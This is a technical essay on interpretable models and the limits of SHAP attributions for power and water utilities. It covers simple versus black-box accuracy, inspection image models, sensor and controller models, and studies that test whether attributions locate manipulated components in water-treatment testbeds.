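Without noise, a complex model might have an error rate of 5% and a simple one 10%. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their error rates become 32% and 34%, only two percentage points apart. With a tolerance of three points, the simple model is in the Rashomon set only in the noisy case. Noise also makes flexible models harder to fit, because they can overfit to chance patterns.

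The source of the noise matters. If insulation fails partly by chance, the simple model is almost as good as the complex one. But if maintenance crews have recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the two models score similarly only against those records, and the complex one is still five points better at predicting what happens to the equipment. If a utility's models all appear to perform about equally, it should check its labels for errors before concluding that the simplest model is good enough.

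The argument does not apply to security assessment, where a simulator supplies noise-free outcomes. It also fails when simple models are not spread through the model class. For example, a short decision tree that splits on individual pixels is unlikely to come close to the accuracy of a good image classifier, even if many neural networks perform equally well.

A noise-free problem can still have a short solution if the underlying law is short, as with Hamilton and colleagues' linear line flows. Billa and colleagues excluded synthetic datasets based on physics equations from their comparison because these could favour methods able to recover the equation. Excluding them is sensible for a general benchmark, but that possible advantage is a reason for a utility to try symbolic regression on problems governed by known physics.

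Membership of the Rashomon set depends on average loss, so a designer still has to compare the candidates on rare conditions.

### Inspection photographs

Utilities use image models to look for cracked insulators, rust and missing bolts in photographs from drones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and several colleagues, argued that interpretable neural networks for vision already existed and lost no accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. The two main designs are prototype networks and concept-based networks.

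A prototype network stores small patches from its training photographs, such as the edge of a cracked insulator. It classifies a new photograph by comparing it with each patch and adding up the similarities. An engineer can see which stored patch the network matched and where. If the network matched a patch of sky, the engineer can delete that patch. However, the network measures similarity with thousands of internal numbers that nobody can interpret. It may match two patches because of the lighting rather than the crack, and an engineer who saw them side by side could not tell.

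A concept-based network first estimates concepts that people can name, such as "rust", "broken disc" and "missing pin". A short, readable model then calculates the verdict from those estimates. If the network reports rust where there is only a shadow, the inspector can correct that estimate and see the verdict change. Someone must label every concept in the training photographs, and the network can miss a kind of damage that nobody included as a concept. The estimates can also carry hidden information. A "rust" score might rise slightly for photographs from an old substation, and the final model could use that to guess the verdict.

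Both designs make the last step readable but leave the step from pixels to patches or concepts opaque. Readable models can't yet replace that step because they need features that people can name.

The loss of interpretability may matter less here than elsewhere, because an inspector can look at a photograph the model has marked and confirm a cracked insulator in seconds without knowing how the model works. This doesn't help with damage the model overlooks, so the utility also needs people to check a random sample of the photographs in which the model found no damage.

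### Fast sensor streams

A vibration or current sensor may produce thousands of readings a second, each of which means little alone. One readable approach is to calculate features that an engineer would recognise, such as the average level, the highest peak and the strength of the vibration at the shaft's turning speed, and give these to an additive model. This works well if the faults show up in those features. Choosing features by hand also means choosing how much time each one should cover, which made a large difference in Jutte and Odyurt's fault detector. The hazelnut results suggest that readable models can lose important detail on sensor data, although those sensors took microwave measurements rather than a continuous stream of readings.

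Prediction speed, at least, is not an obstacle to using interpretable models. In the 2025 benchmark, one tuned explainable boosting machine made 1,000 predictions in about 0.02 seconds, while the foundation model TabDPT took 8.55 seconds.

A second approach builds the physics into the model. The water level in a tank should rise at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's area. With 120 cubic metres an hour coming in, 90 going out and an area of 60 square metres, it should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If it rises by only 0.3, then 12 cubic metres an hour are missing, and the plant has either a leak or a faulty meter. An alarm based on this calculation needs no further explanation. Engineers can add a learned model to predict only the remaining difference, from causes such as evaporation or a meter's usual bias.

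This limits what the learned part can do, but that part can still cause harm. If the training data already contained a slow leak, the learned correction will treat the leak as normal and cancel the evidence of it that the physical equations would have provided. The engineer can guard against this by plotting the correction and capping its size. Many processes also lack equations simple enough to run at the speed of the sensor. Penalizing violations of physical laws during training is a weaker alternative, since it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will obey those laws.

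### Learned controllers

A learned controller is hard to interpret because each action depends on its estimated later effects. Designers can record what the controller does in many situations and fit a small decision tree to those records, as in the 2026 study of grid topology.

A tree that imitates the original controller accurately on the records can still go wrong in use. Suppose its action differs from the controller's in 1% of situations. If it acts every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, and if the differences occur independently, the chance of a day without any is 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 6%. Most differences will be harmless, but some will put the grid in a state that the original controller would have avoided, where the records contain little to guide the tree's next action. Designers can reduce the problem by running the tree in a simulator, recording what the original controller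 would have done in the states the tree reached, and refitting the tree with those cases included.

Engineers can read the distilled tree to see exactly what the new controller will do. The tree doesn't show why those actions are good, because the planning took place in the original controller. For example, an engineer can see that the tree opens a certain switch above 800 megawatts, but may still need a simulation to find out whether that will prove to be a good decision three hours later. Readability therefore makes a controller easier to test but doesn't remove the need for testing.

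### Language-model assistants

Interpretable design is least advanced for the language models that summarise alarms or answer operators' questions. Developers have made some progress with sparse networks, in which most connection weights are zero. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained sparse networks and traced the few connections responsible for simple behaviours, such as closing a quotation with the right type of quotation mark. But these networks were much smaller than the models behind commercial assistants, and sparse networks need far more computing than ordinary networks of the same ability. Utilities cannot buy a capable assistant whose workings their engineers could trace in this way.

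A more practical option is to use the language model to write a readable model. An engineer could describe a pump and its common faults and ask the language model for a ten-line rule. The language model proposes one, an ordinary program fits the thresholds to past data, and the engineer reads and tests the result. Only the rule runs in the plant, so the language model doesn't need to be interpretable. The rule can still be wrong, and a plausible comment beside each line may make reviewers less careful, so the rule needs the same tests as any other model.

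Interpretable models work for tasks with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. They can't replace an AI assistant that must read a maintenance report or explain an unfamiliar combination of alarms. For those tasks, the utility has to rely instead on source documents that the operator can check, and on denying the assistant access to the controls. The assistant's own written reasons are not a substitute, because they may not describe how it reached its answer.

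### A test of feasibility

Rudin's milder rule would have organisations report how well interpretable methods did before introducing a black box. For that report to mean anything, the utility or its vendor has to make a serious attempt. A reasonable test for tables of measurements would go as follows:

1. Choose the measure of success before fitting any model. It should include a separate score for rare, dangerous conditions and the number of false alarms that operators can handle.
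2. Fit a readable model and go through it with people who know the plant. Correct the data and features they object to, and use the corrected version for every model in the comparison.
3. Try an additive model with pairwise terms and at least one optimal tree, rule list or scoring system. Where physics largely determines the outcome, also search for a short formula. Linear regression alone is not enough.
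4. Compare these with boosted trees and a current tabular foundation model. Put similar effort into tuning each one, and test them all on a later period and, if possible, on equipment that none of them has seen.
5. Report the gap in missed events, false alarms or megawatts of extra reserve, with its uncertainty.
6. Look up the cases in which the black box did better. If they have something in common, add the missing feature or interaction to the readable model and repeat the comparison on fresh data.
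7. State how many terms the readable model has, and have an engineer who didn't build it explain several of its predictions.

Designers are most likely to skip the sixth step, although Kruse and colleagues used it to find the missing solar term in their formula for frequency jumps. The seventh step prevents vendors from cheating by satisfying the rule with an additive model of 2,000 terms.

A utility could reasonably conclude that no interpretable model is good enough if a gap in accuracy remains after these steps, is larger than its uncertainty and has consequences that the plant's engineers consider serious. The utility should estimate that uncertainty by resampling whole weeks, not single hours, because days close together tend to have similar errors. With only 18 serious events, as in the Bronx test, hardly any comparison could separate two good models. When there are too few events to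 decide, as will often happen, the interpretable model should be the default because engineers can at least check it against what they know.

A fully readable model is seldom realistic for images and text, so the utility should report how much of the calculation it made readable. For example, it might show that it tried a concept-based network and how many more defects that network missed than an ordinary one.

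A large grid company can do the work in these steps itself. A small waterworks would have to ask its vendor for the results, ideally on data from several similar plants. Both should date their conclusions, because foundation models changed the ranking of methods for tabular data within about a year, and an interpretable model that was not accurate enough with two winters of data may do better with five.

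## Do Shapley values show what the model does?

If a utility finds that only a black-box model is accurate enough, it will probably explain the model with SHAP. Engineers who look at a SHAP chart want to know which inputs the model uses and what would change its output. Shapley's theorem guarantees that the shares assigned to the inputs add up and that inputs with equal contributions get equal shares, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers can learn either of these things from the shares. Critics have built simple cases in which they can't. Defenders reply that the critics misread the shares in most of these cases.

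### A share is not the effect of a change

In the overload example, the attribution assigned 35 of the 60 extra points of risk to high load and 25 to the loss of a neighbouring line. But returning the load to normal would cut the risk by 50 points, and restoring the line would cut it by 40. These effects add up to 90 points, so they can't match shares that must add up to 60. They total more because either change would remove the 30 points that arise only when both conditions hold.

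The sign of a share can mislead too. Suppose a model's demand forecast falls as the weather warms towards 18 °C. On a morning of −5 °C, forecast demand is well above its yearly average, so temperature gets a positive share, perhaps 120 megawatts. A reader could conclude that higher temperatures raise the forecast, when one more degree would lower it. On a morning of 8 °C, the share might be zero because the forecast at that temperature equals its average, even if each extra degree still lowers the forecast by 15 megawatts.

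In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues warn against both mistakes. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain why such readings fail. SHAP combines today's input values with values from the reference data, and never tests small changes to today's inputs. A Shapley value therefore has no fixed relation to the slope of the model's output, although many people believe it describes how the model behaves close to the case in question.

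Defenders of Shapley values can accept all this, since an operator who wants to know the effect of restoring a line can rerun the model once with the line in service. They are right, but they are conceding a major limitation, because operators mostly need to choose between actions and the standard chart doesn't compare them.

### Two sensors that always agree

Plants often measure the same quantity twice. Suppose sensors A and B always give the same reading, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and both now read 1. The model outputs A's reading and does not use B's.

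The shares depend on whether the program uses SHAP's original value function, called *conditional*, or the newer *marginal* one, which can mix values from different cases.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither reading known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A known | 1 | 1 |
| Only B known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of A** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Share of B** | **0.25** | **0** |

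The conditional version gives half the credit to a sensor the model never reads. This looks like a breach of the null-player property, but Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out that the property concerns the value function, not the model. Someone who knows only B can work out A, so B does add something to the value function. The problem is not confined to identical sensors. Take a linear model with two features, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose the model gives the first a weight of zero. The conditional share of that unused feature is

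φ₁ = (ρ/2) β₂x₁,

where ρ is the correlation between the two features, β₂ is the weight of the feature the model does use and x₁ is the unused feature's value. With a correlation of 0.8, the unused feature still gets a share of 0.4β₂x₁.

The marginal version correctly gives B a share of 0, but it has to run the model on impossible readings, such as A at 1 and B at 0. That is harmless here because the model ignores B. However, a neural network trained only on matching readings could output almost anything when the readings differ. Suppose it outputs −1 when A is 1 and B is 0, and 0 when A is 0 and B is 1. It behaves exactly like the first model on matching readings, but now the marginal share of A is 0 and that of B is 0.5. The shares change only because the two models respond differently to mismatched readings, which would matter if a sensor failed but not while both sensors work.

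Rozenfeld describes a compromise that some researchers have proposed. Engineers should use the marginal version to explain the model, because it is "true to the model", and the conditional version to explore relationships in the data, because it is "true to the data". Rozenfeld rejects this use of the conditional version. A causal analysis would give the full 0.5 to A if A caused B, or to B if B caused A. The conditional result of 0.25 each averages these two cases, and neither is true when the sensors measure the same tank. Rozenfeld therefore recommends the marginal version and treats its impossible inputs as a practical problem that engineers can often reduce.

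The marginal version seems the right choice for finding faults in a model. If sensor A fails and sticks at 0, the first model's output drops to 0, whatever B reads. An engineer would expect this from the marginal chart, but the conditional chart suggests that B also affects the output. The conditional version may help someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the plant, although analyzing the data directly could show that without the model.

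Duplicate sensors can also make an accurate marginal chart misleading. Suppose temperature adds 130 megawatts to a forecast and the hour adds 80. If the model averages two thermometers, each thermometer is credited with 65 megawatts, and the hour becomes the longest bar. Grouping related features, as the dashboard for Britain's reserves did, puts temperature first again.

### A decisive feature with a share of zero

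Shapley values can also assign strange shares when features are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives several examples, one of which is easy to adapt to a power line. A regulator is on or off and the wind is high or low, with all four combinations equally likely. When the regulator is on, it holds the line's flow at 1.0. When it is off, the flow is −0.5 in low wind and 1.5 in high wind. Today the regulator is on and the wind is high, so a perfect model outputs 1.0.

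The average output over the four cases is 0.75. It rises to 1.0 if we know only that the regulator is on, and to 1.25 if we know only that the wind is high.

| Order | Added by regulator | Added by high wind |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator first | 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Wind first | 1.0 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The regulator alone determines today's flow, so a drop in the wind would not change it. But the chart would show a bar for the wind and none for the regulator.

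Defenders can answer that the values correctly average over the baseline. Each feature's share is the mean of four comparisons, one with each reference case. The regulator gets 0.5 and the wind 1.0 when the reference is low wind and no regulator. The regulator gets −0.5 and the wind 0 when the reference is high wind and no regulator. Both get 0 in the other two comparisons. The regulator's share is therefore zero because two real and opposite effects cancel. An engineer who wants to know what the regulator is doing today should use only the comparison with high wind and no regulator, where SHAP gives the right answer.

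Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipated a related defence, that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different kinds of importance. They answer that they can build models in which the feature with the largest Shapley value plays no part in explaining or changing the output. They also judge the method by the claims that made it popular. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they quote an early paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0.

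Much of this dispute is about what "no influence" means. The wind has no influence on the flow while the regulator is on, but it does influence the averages SHAP uses to calculate the shares. The mathematics is correct, but the critics are right that a reader of today's chart would probably misread it.

A separate group reached a similar conclusion about the axioms in database research, where researchers use Shapley values to measure how much each stored fact contributes to a query's answer. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) found that when they translated the four axioms into this setting in the usual way, only two were clearly desirable and one made no sense. The fact that Shapley values are the only rule that satisfies the axioms is a weaker reason to use them if the axioms don't express what people want from an explanation.

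It is unclear how often trained models produce such reversals. Létoffé and colleagues show that reversals can occur in smooth models as well as in ones whose output jumps, but they built these models to demonstrate the problem. Still, the examples depend on one feature cancelling the effect of another, which is what regulators, circuit breakers and interlocks are designed to do, so models of power and water systems may be more prone to reversals than most.

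### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues framed the misreading of attributions as a mathematical test. An engineer sees only the attribution for today's case and has to decide which of two descriptions fits the model's behaviour near it, such as whether the forecast rises or falls over the next few degrees of warming. The engineer's rule for deciding has a sensitivity, the share of rising models it recognises, and a specificity, the share of falling models it recognises. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, and always answering "rising" gives 100% and 0%. For any guess that ignores the attribution, the two add up to 100%.

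The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency property. Linearity here means that if the model adds up one curve per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the case.

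No rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 100% if two assumptions hold. The first is that the feature can vary around today's value and some of the baseline lies outside the range the engineer is asking about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

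The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose two models both forecast 1,000 megawatts at 0 °C, but as the day warms, one forecast falls and the other rises. Their predictions for hot summer days can be adjusted so that both average 900 megawatts over the year. Temperature's share at 0 °C is then 1,000 − 900 = 100 megawatts in both models, so it doesn't show which forecast rises and which falls. With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise adjust the model's predictions far from the case being explained until the share takes whatever value they want.

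This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that every attribution from a real model is random. An engineer who already knows that warming reduces winter demand isn't relying on the attribution alone. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a result about averages. They considered curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For certain baselines, the sign of the share gave the wrong direction in more than a quarter of cases.

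They then ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of images. For each, they trained ten neural networks and took 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Methods based on local slopes did considerably better on some of the tables but no better than guessing on images.

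These experiments date from 2022, and none used infrastructure data. They also measured small changes around a case, which SHAP was not designed to describe, although many people use it for that purpose. The theorem still applies, because newer, more flexible models meet its assumptions at least as easily.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice is to define the question and then query the model directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere in a range of width δ, and knows that it can't change by more than L per unit. If it does change that much, n random queries will reveal it with probability

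1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. Take a forecast that can change by at most 20 megawatts per degree, a range of 10 degrees and a change of 20 megawatts. Each query then has a 20% chance of revealing the change, so ten queries give 89% and 20 give 99%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 runs to detect a small effect more than 90% of the time. The slow foundation model in the 2025 benchmark would take about three minutes to complete that many, which is acceptable for a designer but too long for an operator with two minutes to act. Most questions are simpler. For example, trying 20 values for each of 66 features, one at a time, takes only 1,320 runs.

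A SHAP chart can still help engineers decide which questions to ask, especially when the model has many features. But once they have a specific question, rerunning the model is usually the better way to answer it.

### Sampling noise and the choice of baseline

Even a reader who interprets the shares correctly may see inaccurate numbers, because most programs estimate them from random samples. Suppose the change in output when a feature switches to today's value varies between draws with a standard deviation of 60 megawatts. With 100 draws, the estimated share has a standard error of 60/√100 = 6 megawatts. If two features have true shares of 45 and 40 megawatts, and their errors are independent, the chart will list them in the wrong order about 28% of the time. With 10,000 draws the order would almost never be wrong, and TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind.

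More samples can't correct an unsuitable baseline. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) studied a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. SHAP replaced missing words with random ones, and it usually ranked "plot" and "but" incorrectly even with more samples. Replacing the missing words with ones that fitted the sentence also gave misleading rankings. The evidence is modest because Lu chose the "correct" ranking from candidates that language researchers had suggested.

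Two sensible baselines can give Shapley values with opposite signs. Suppose that in an additive model of electricity demand, a temperature of 5 °C adds 40 megawatts relative to the yearly average, while the temperature on an average January day adds 100. On a January day of 5 °C, the Shapley value for temperature is +40 megawatts with the whole year as the baseline and −60 with January as the baseline. Both values are correct, and the forecast is the same. A control room that shows either value should therefore state the baseline beside it. Operators would probably find the comparison with a normal January day more useful.

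Attributions can also shift when the data or the model changes slightly. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, tested this on several tasks, including forecasting electricity load in five Norwegian zones with a neural network. They added noise to the inputs, duplicated features, and compared attributions from successive hours and successive stages of training. They report that SHAP was unstable in all these respects. The test is less convincing than it sounds, because the method they favour scores zero drift by construction, as would any explanation that never changed. One of SHAP's drift values on another dataset is negative, which should be impossible for a distance. Attributions should also change from hour to hour if the reasons for the load change. A utility can run a simpler check by retraining its model several times and checking whether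 the largest attributions keep their order.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) note in *The Explanation Game* that someone could also build a model to make such explanations misleading, since its behaviour on inputs of no practical interest can shift the scores.

### Repairs and their costs

Showing interactions separately would help with both the overload and regulator examples. Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which give separate numbers to groups of up to n features. With n = 2, the overload chart would show 20 points for load, 10 for the outage and 30 for the two together. An operator could then work out that restoring the line would remove the 10 and the 30, or 40 points. This subtraction works because the baseline is a single case in which the line is in service.

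In the regulator example, the chart would start from the average of 0.75 and show +0.25 for the regulator, +0.5 for high wind and −0.5 for the pair. The regulator is now visible, and the negative number for the pair shows that the regulator cancels the effect of the wind.

The drawback is that the explanation can get very long, since a model with 66 features has 2,145 pairs and 45,760 groups of three. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict people's incomes relied on interactions among many features at once, so a chart of pairs would not have been enough. Two similar methods, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap, have the same limitation.

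Causal versions of SHAP address correlated features. Rozenfeld describes methods that weight the orders in which features join to match a causal diagram, and another method, Shapley Flow, that assigns shares to the links in the diagram. If hot weather raises load and load raises the risk of overload, these methods can credit temperature with the load it causes. Someone has to supply at least part of the diagram, which is more realistic for a power grid than in many fields because engineers know many of the causes. Any error in the diagram will carry over into the shares. The methods also give up symmetry, so the claim that SHAP is the only fair rule no longer holds for them.

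The confidence intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues describe only the uncertainty in a feature's average importance over many cases. The intervals concern the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which any model only estimates, so they don't directly describe the model a utility has installed. They also rely on the assumption that combining some values from one case with the rest from another produces inputs that could really occur. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption generally fails when the combined inputs fall outside the range of the real data. For example, if two sensors always agree, taking their readings from different cases could produce a disagreement that never occurs.

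The critics propose explanations based on logic instead of averages. An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. In the regulator example, that set contains only the regulator. A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose values could be changed to alter the output, which is close to what an operator needs to know. Suppose a control room raises an alarm when the overload risk exceeds 50%. Load and the outage would each be a contrastive explanation, because returning either to normal would end the alarm.

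To turn such explanations into scores, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function to

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise.

The regulator then scores 1 and the wind scores 0. A feature that appears in no abductive explanation scores 0, and every other feature scores more than 0. For a forecast in megawatts, the engineer must first decide how small a change counts as no change.

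These scores don't measure the size or direction of an effect. A yes-or-no value also treats two sets of features alike if neither guarantees the output, even when one comes much closer. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) accept that their earlier scores were too coarse for this reason. Their finer version measures how many counterexamples each feature rules out. A program can calculate this version quickly for decision trees, but in the worst case the number of explanations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

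Guarantees also take a lot of computation for neural networks. Proving that a few features determine a network's output is a form of the verification that Giraud and colleagues needed minutes to attempt, and one set of scores can require a very large number of such proofs. The nuSHAP program from Marques-Silva and colleagues avoids these proofs by checking only a sample of cases. It samples joining orders until each score has a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the exact value for that sample. The scores are not necessarily accurate for the model itself, so the strict guarantee is lost. However, a sample of real plant data would contain no impossible readings, whereas the full logical test allows every combination of values.

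In tests on ten tables of data, nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per explanation, while SHAP took from almost no time to 28 seconds. Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' rankings of the top five features, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements. Low overlap also doesn't show which program was wrong, because they measure different things. nuSHAP is a promising prototype, but a utility has little reason yet to replace SHAP with it everywhere.

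### Why additive models are different

Most of these problems come from interactions, so they largely disappear in an additive model without pairwise terms. Switching feature j from a reference value to today's value changes the output of such a model by the same amount whatever the other features are. Every joining order therefore gives the same contribution, and the marginal Shapley value is

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

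which is the height of the feature's curve, fⱼ, today minus its average height. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds even if the features are strongly correlated. In the additive model that forecast 1,100 megawatts for a cold Monday, SHAP would recover the model's own terms.

The difficulties with complex models are then much easier to manage. A sensor the model ignores gets a share of zero, and impossible combinations of readings don't distort the shares because the model has no terms that combine readings. Changing the baseline moves a sensor's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. A single share still can't show the slope, since it is only one point on the curve. But plotting the shares for many cases traces the whole curve, and an engineer can use it to read the effect of any change in that sensor's reading.

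For an additive model with pairwise terms, ordinary SHAP again splits each pair's effect between its two features. An engineer would need the version with n = 2 to recover the terms exactly.

SHAP is thus most informative for models that engineers could read without it, but it can also help designers check whether a black box is nearly additive. If the dots in every feature's dependence plot lie close to a single curve, the model is nearly additive on the data tested, and its SHAP charts are fairly safe to read. The designer should then also try fitting an additive model, because it would probably predict almost as well. If the dots scatter widely, the model relies on interactions that a standard chart hides, and the designer should examine those interactions or query the model directly before relying on the shares.

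## Do attributions help engineers find faults?

A Shapley value might lead an engineer to the faulty component even if it doesn't show what a change would do. Researchers have tested this by causing faults on purpose and checking whether the attributions point to them. They have falsified sensors or switched valves in plants, and trained models to rely on misleading signals.

In the most thorough plant study, *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), Fung, Zeng and Bauer examined 156 manipulations of industrial control systems (ICS). Of these, 43 were in SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore; 24 were in WADI, a related water-distribution system; and 89 were in a simulated chemical plant. Each manipulation replaced the true values of a sensor or an actuator, a device such as a pump or valve that acts on the process.

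### From prediction errors to a list of suspects

The detectors in this study learned only from normal operation. The three neural ones take the last 50 readings from every component and predict the next. If component j's actual reading is xⱼ and the prediction is x̂ⱼ, its error is

sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

The detector raises an alarm when the average of these errors over all components exceeds a threshold. Fung and colleagues set the threshold so high that only 0.05% of normal readings exceeded it.

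Suppose a plant has four components and a threshold of 0.5, and an intruder falsifies the tank level. The table shows how far each reading is from its prediction.

| Component | Soon after the start | Two minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level (falsified) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Inflow | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Outflow | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pump current | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Average squared error** | **0.64** | **0.60** |

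The simplest way to find the cause of an alarm is to rank the components by their prediction errors. Soon after the false tank level starts, this puts the tank level first. Two minutes later, all 50 readings in the model's input include the false level, so the model predicts that it will continue. The plant's controller has also changed the flows in response to the false level. The inflow now ranks first and the tank level last. The detector would raise an alarm at either time.

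An attribution method instead estimates which inputs produced the error. SHAP needs a single output to explain, so Fung and colleagues, like earlier researchers, applied it to the prediction with the largest error. Two minutes into the example, SHAP would divide the inflow prediction among the past readings of all four components. The tank level might get a large share because the inflow normally depends on it, so an attribution could trace a side effect back to its cause.

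Fung and colleagues tried eight attribution methods. Besides SHAP, the best were saliency maps and LEMNA. Saliency maps multiply each input by the slope of the total error, while LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models around the case being explained.

### How often the list was right

An earlier study located eight of ten attacks on SWaT from a few of the largest errors but did not examine the other 22 attacks in the data. On the full set of manipulations, the manipulated component had the largest error in only 24% to 39% of the cases that the neural detectors caught. Its error was among the ten largest in 66% to 72% of cases.

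Fung and colleagues divided the true component's rank by the number of components to compare plants of different sizes. On SWaT, which has 51 components, a score of 0.2 means about tenth place, and a random order would score about 0.5. At the moment of detection, SHAP averaged 0.19 to 0.22, depending on the detector, and raw errors averaged 0.14 to 0.19. SHAP was clearly better than chance but worse than ranking components by their raw errors, which the detector had already calculated.

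One of the two statistical detectors was extremely readable, because it predicted each component from its own last ten readings with a linear formula. Yet the component with the largest prediction error was the manipulated one in only 8% of cases, probably because the detector ignored how components affect each other. So a readable detector doesn't necessarily locate faults better. An alarm based on a tank's water balance would help more, since it is readable and also represents how the tank's level depends on the flows.

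SHAP may have described the detectors accurately despite its poor results. In a separate benchmark, Fung and colleagues changed one input and kept everything else fixed. In that test, SHAP beat raw errors on both water systems, though not on the chemical plant. But a real plant reacts to a false reading. If a falsified tank level causes an unusual flow, and the flow sets off the alarm, a faithful attribution may give the flow the largest share.

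### Why the moment of the alarm matters

If the alarm comes five seconds after an attack begins, most of the 50 readings the attribution method examines are still normal. If it comes after ten minutes, the readings mostly reflect the attack's side effects. SHAP did best on attacks detected 50 to 99 seconds after they started, with average ranks of 0.07 to 0.11, but only 8% to 14% of detected attacks were caught in that window.

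Fung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 50 readings, starting exactly when the attack did. The table gives the average ranks for the three neural detectors (lower is better).

| Method | At the alarm | Readings from the start of the attack | Same readings, attacks the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 0.14–0.19 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.33–0.38 |
| SHAP | 0.19–0.22 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.17–0.20 |
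| LEMNA | 0.24–0.25 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.11–0.14 |

They conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the timing is right. This is true of LEMNA, but SHAP only drew level.

Attributions may be most useful for investigating an attack afterward. Control room operators don't know exactly when an attack began, but an engineer studying the stored data the next day can try several starting times. Attributions worked almost as well on attacks the detector had missed, for which raw errors were much less informative.

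### Valves, gradual changes and combined methods

On/off actuators were the hardest to identify. With ideal timing, SHAP's average rank was 0.15 to 0.18 for sensors and 0.04 to 0.06 for actuators with a continuous range, but 0.28 to 0.33 for on/off actuators. Raw errors did no better on these actuators. Fung and colleagues suspect that attribution methods fail here because they treat an on/off state as an ordinary number. If 0 means closed and 1 means open, a method may test the model with a valve at 0.4, a state that never occurs.

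Gradual changes were also harder to detect and attribute. In five simulated cases, Fung and colleagues compared a sudden false value with one that crept up to the same level. One detector took about 1,230 seconds to detect the gradual change, compared with 200 for the sudden one, and SHAP's average rank worsened from 0.22 to 0.36. Five cases are few, but a sensor slowly drifting out of calibration would look much the same, so the problem probably extends to ordinary faults.

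Because the methods failed in different situations, a combination did best. Raw errors were better for sensors and at the moment of the alarm, while saliency maps and LEMNA were better for continuous actuators and with well-timed readings. After putting the three on a common scale, Fung and colleagues scored each component as

- error + saliency + LEMNA, for a sensor
- error + β × (saliency + LEMNA), for an actuator.

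A weight β of 2.5 worked best, with readings taken 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose the weight by comparing results on the same attacks, so the gain at another plant may be smaller. The combination did not include SHAP.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that ordinary SHAP locates faults poorly, but they also show that other attribution methods can do much better.

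*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups all the readings from each component into a single player before computing Shapley values. The paper's SWaT detector used 69 features at ten successive instants, which ordinary SHAP treats as 690 separate players. Grouping reduces these to 44. Of 21 detected attacks, ShaTS ranked the right component first in 14, compared with 6 for ordinary SHAP, and picked the right one of the plant's six stages in 19, compared with 8.

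However, Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained the detector on labelled attacks. They also split every block of 1,000 readings between training and testing, so parts of the same attack could appear in both. An engineer facing a new kind of attack would have no examples of it to train on.

A year later, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on SWaT with detectors trained only on normal operation. The table shows the share of manipulated components that each method ranked near the top, using the paper's main detector. The last row shows the share calculated for a random ranking of 51 components.

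| Method | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues' best method | 53.7% | 69.4% |
| Random order | 5.9% | 19.6% |

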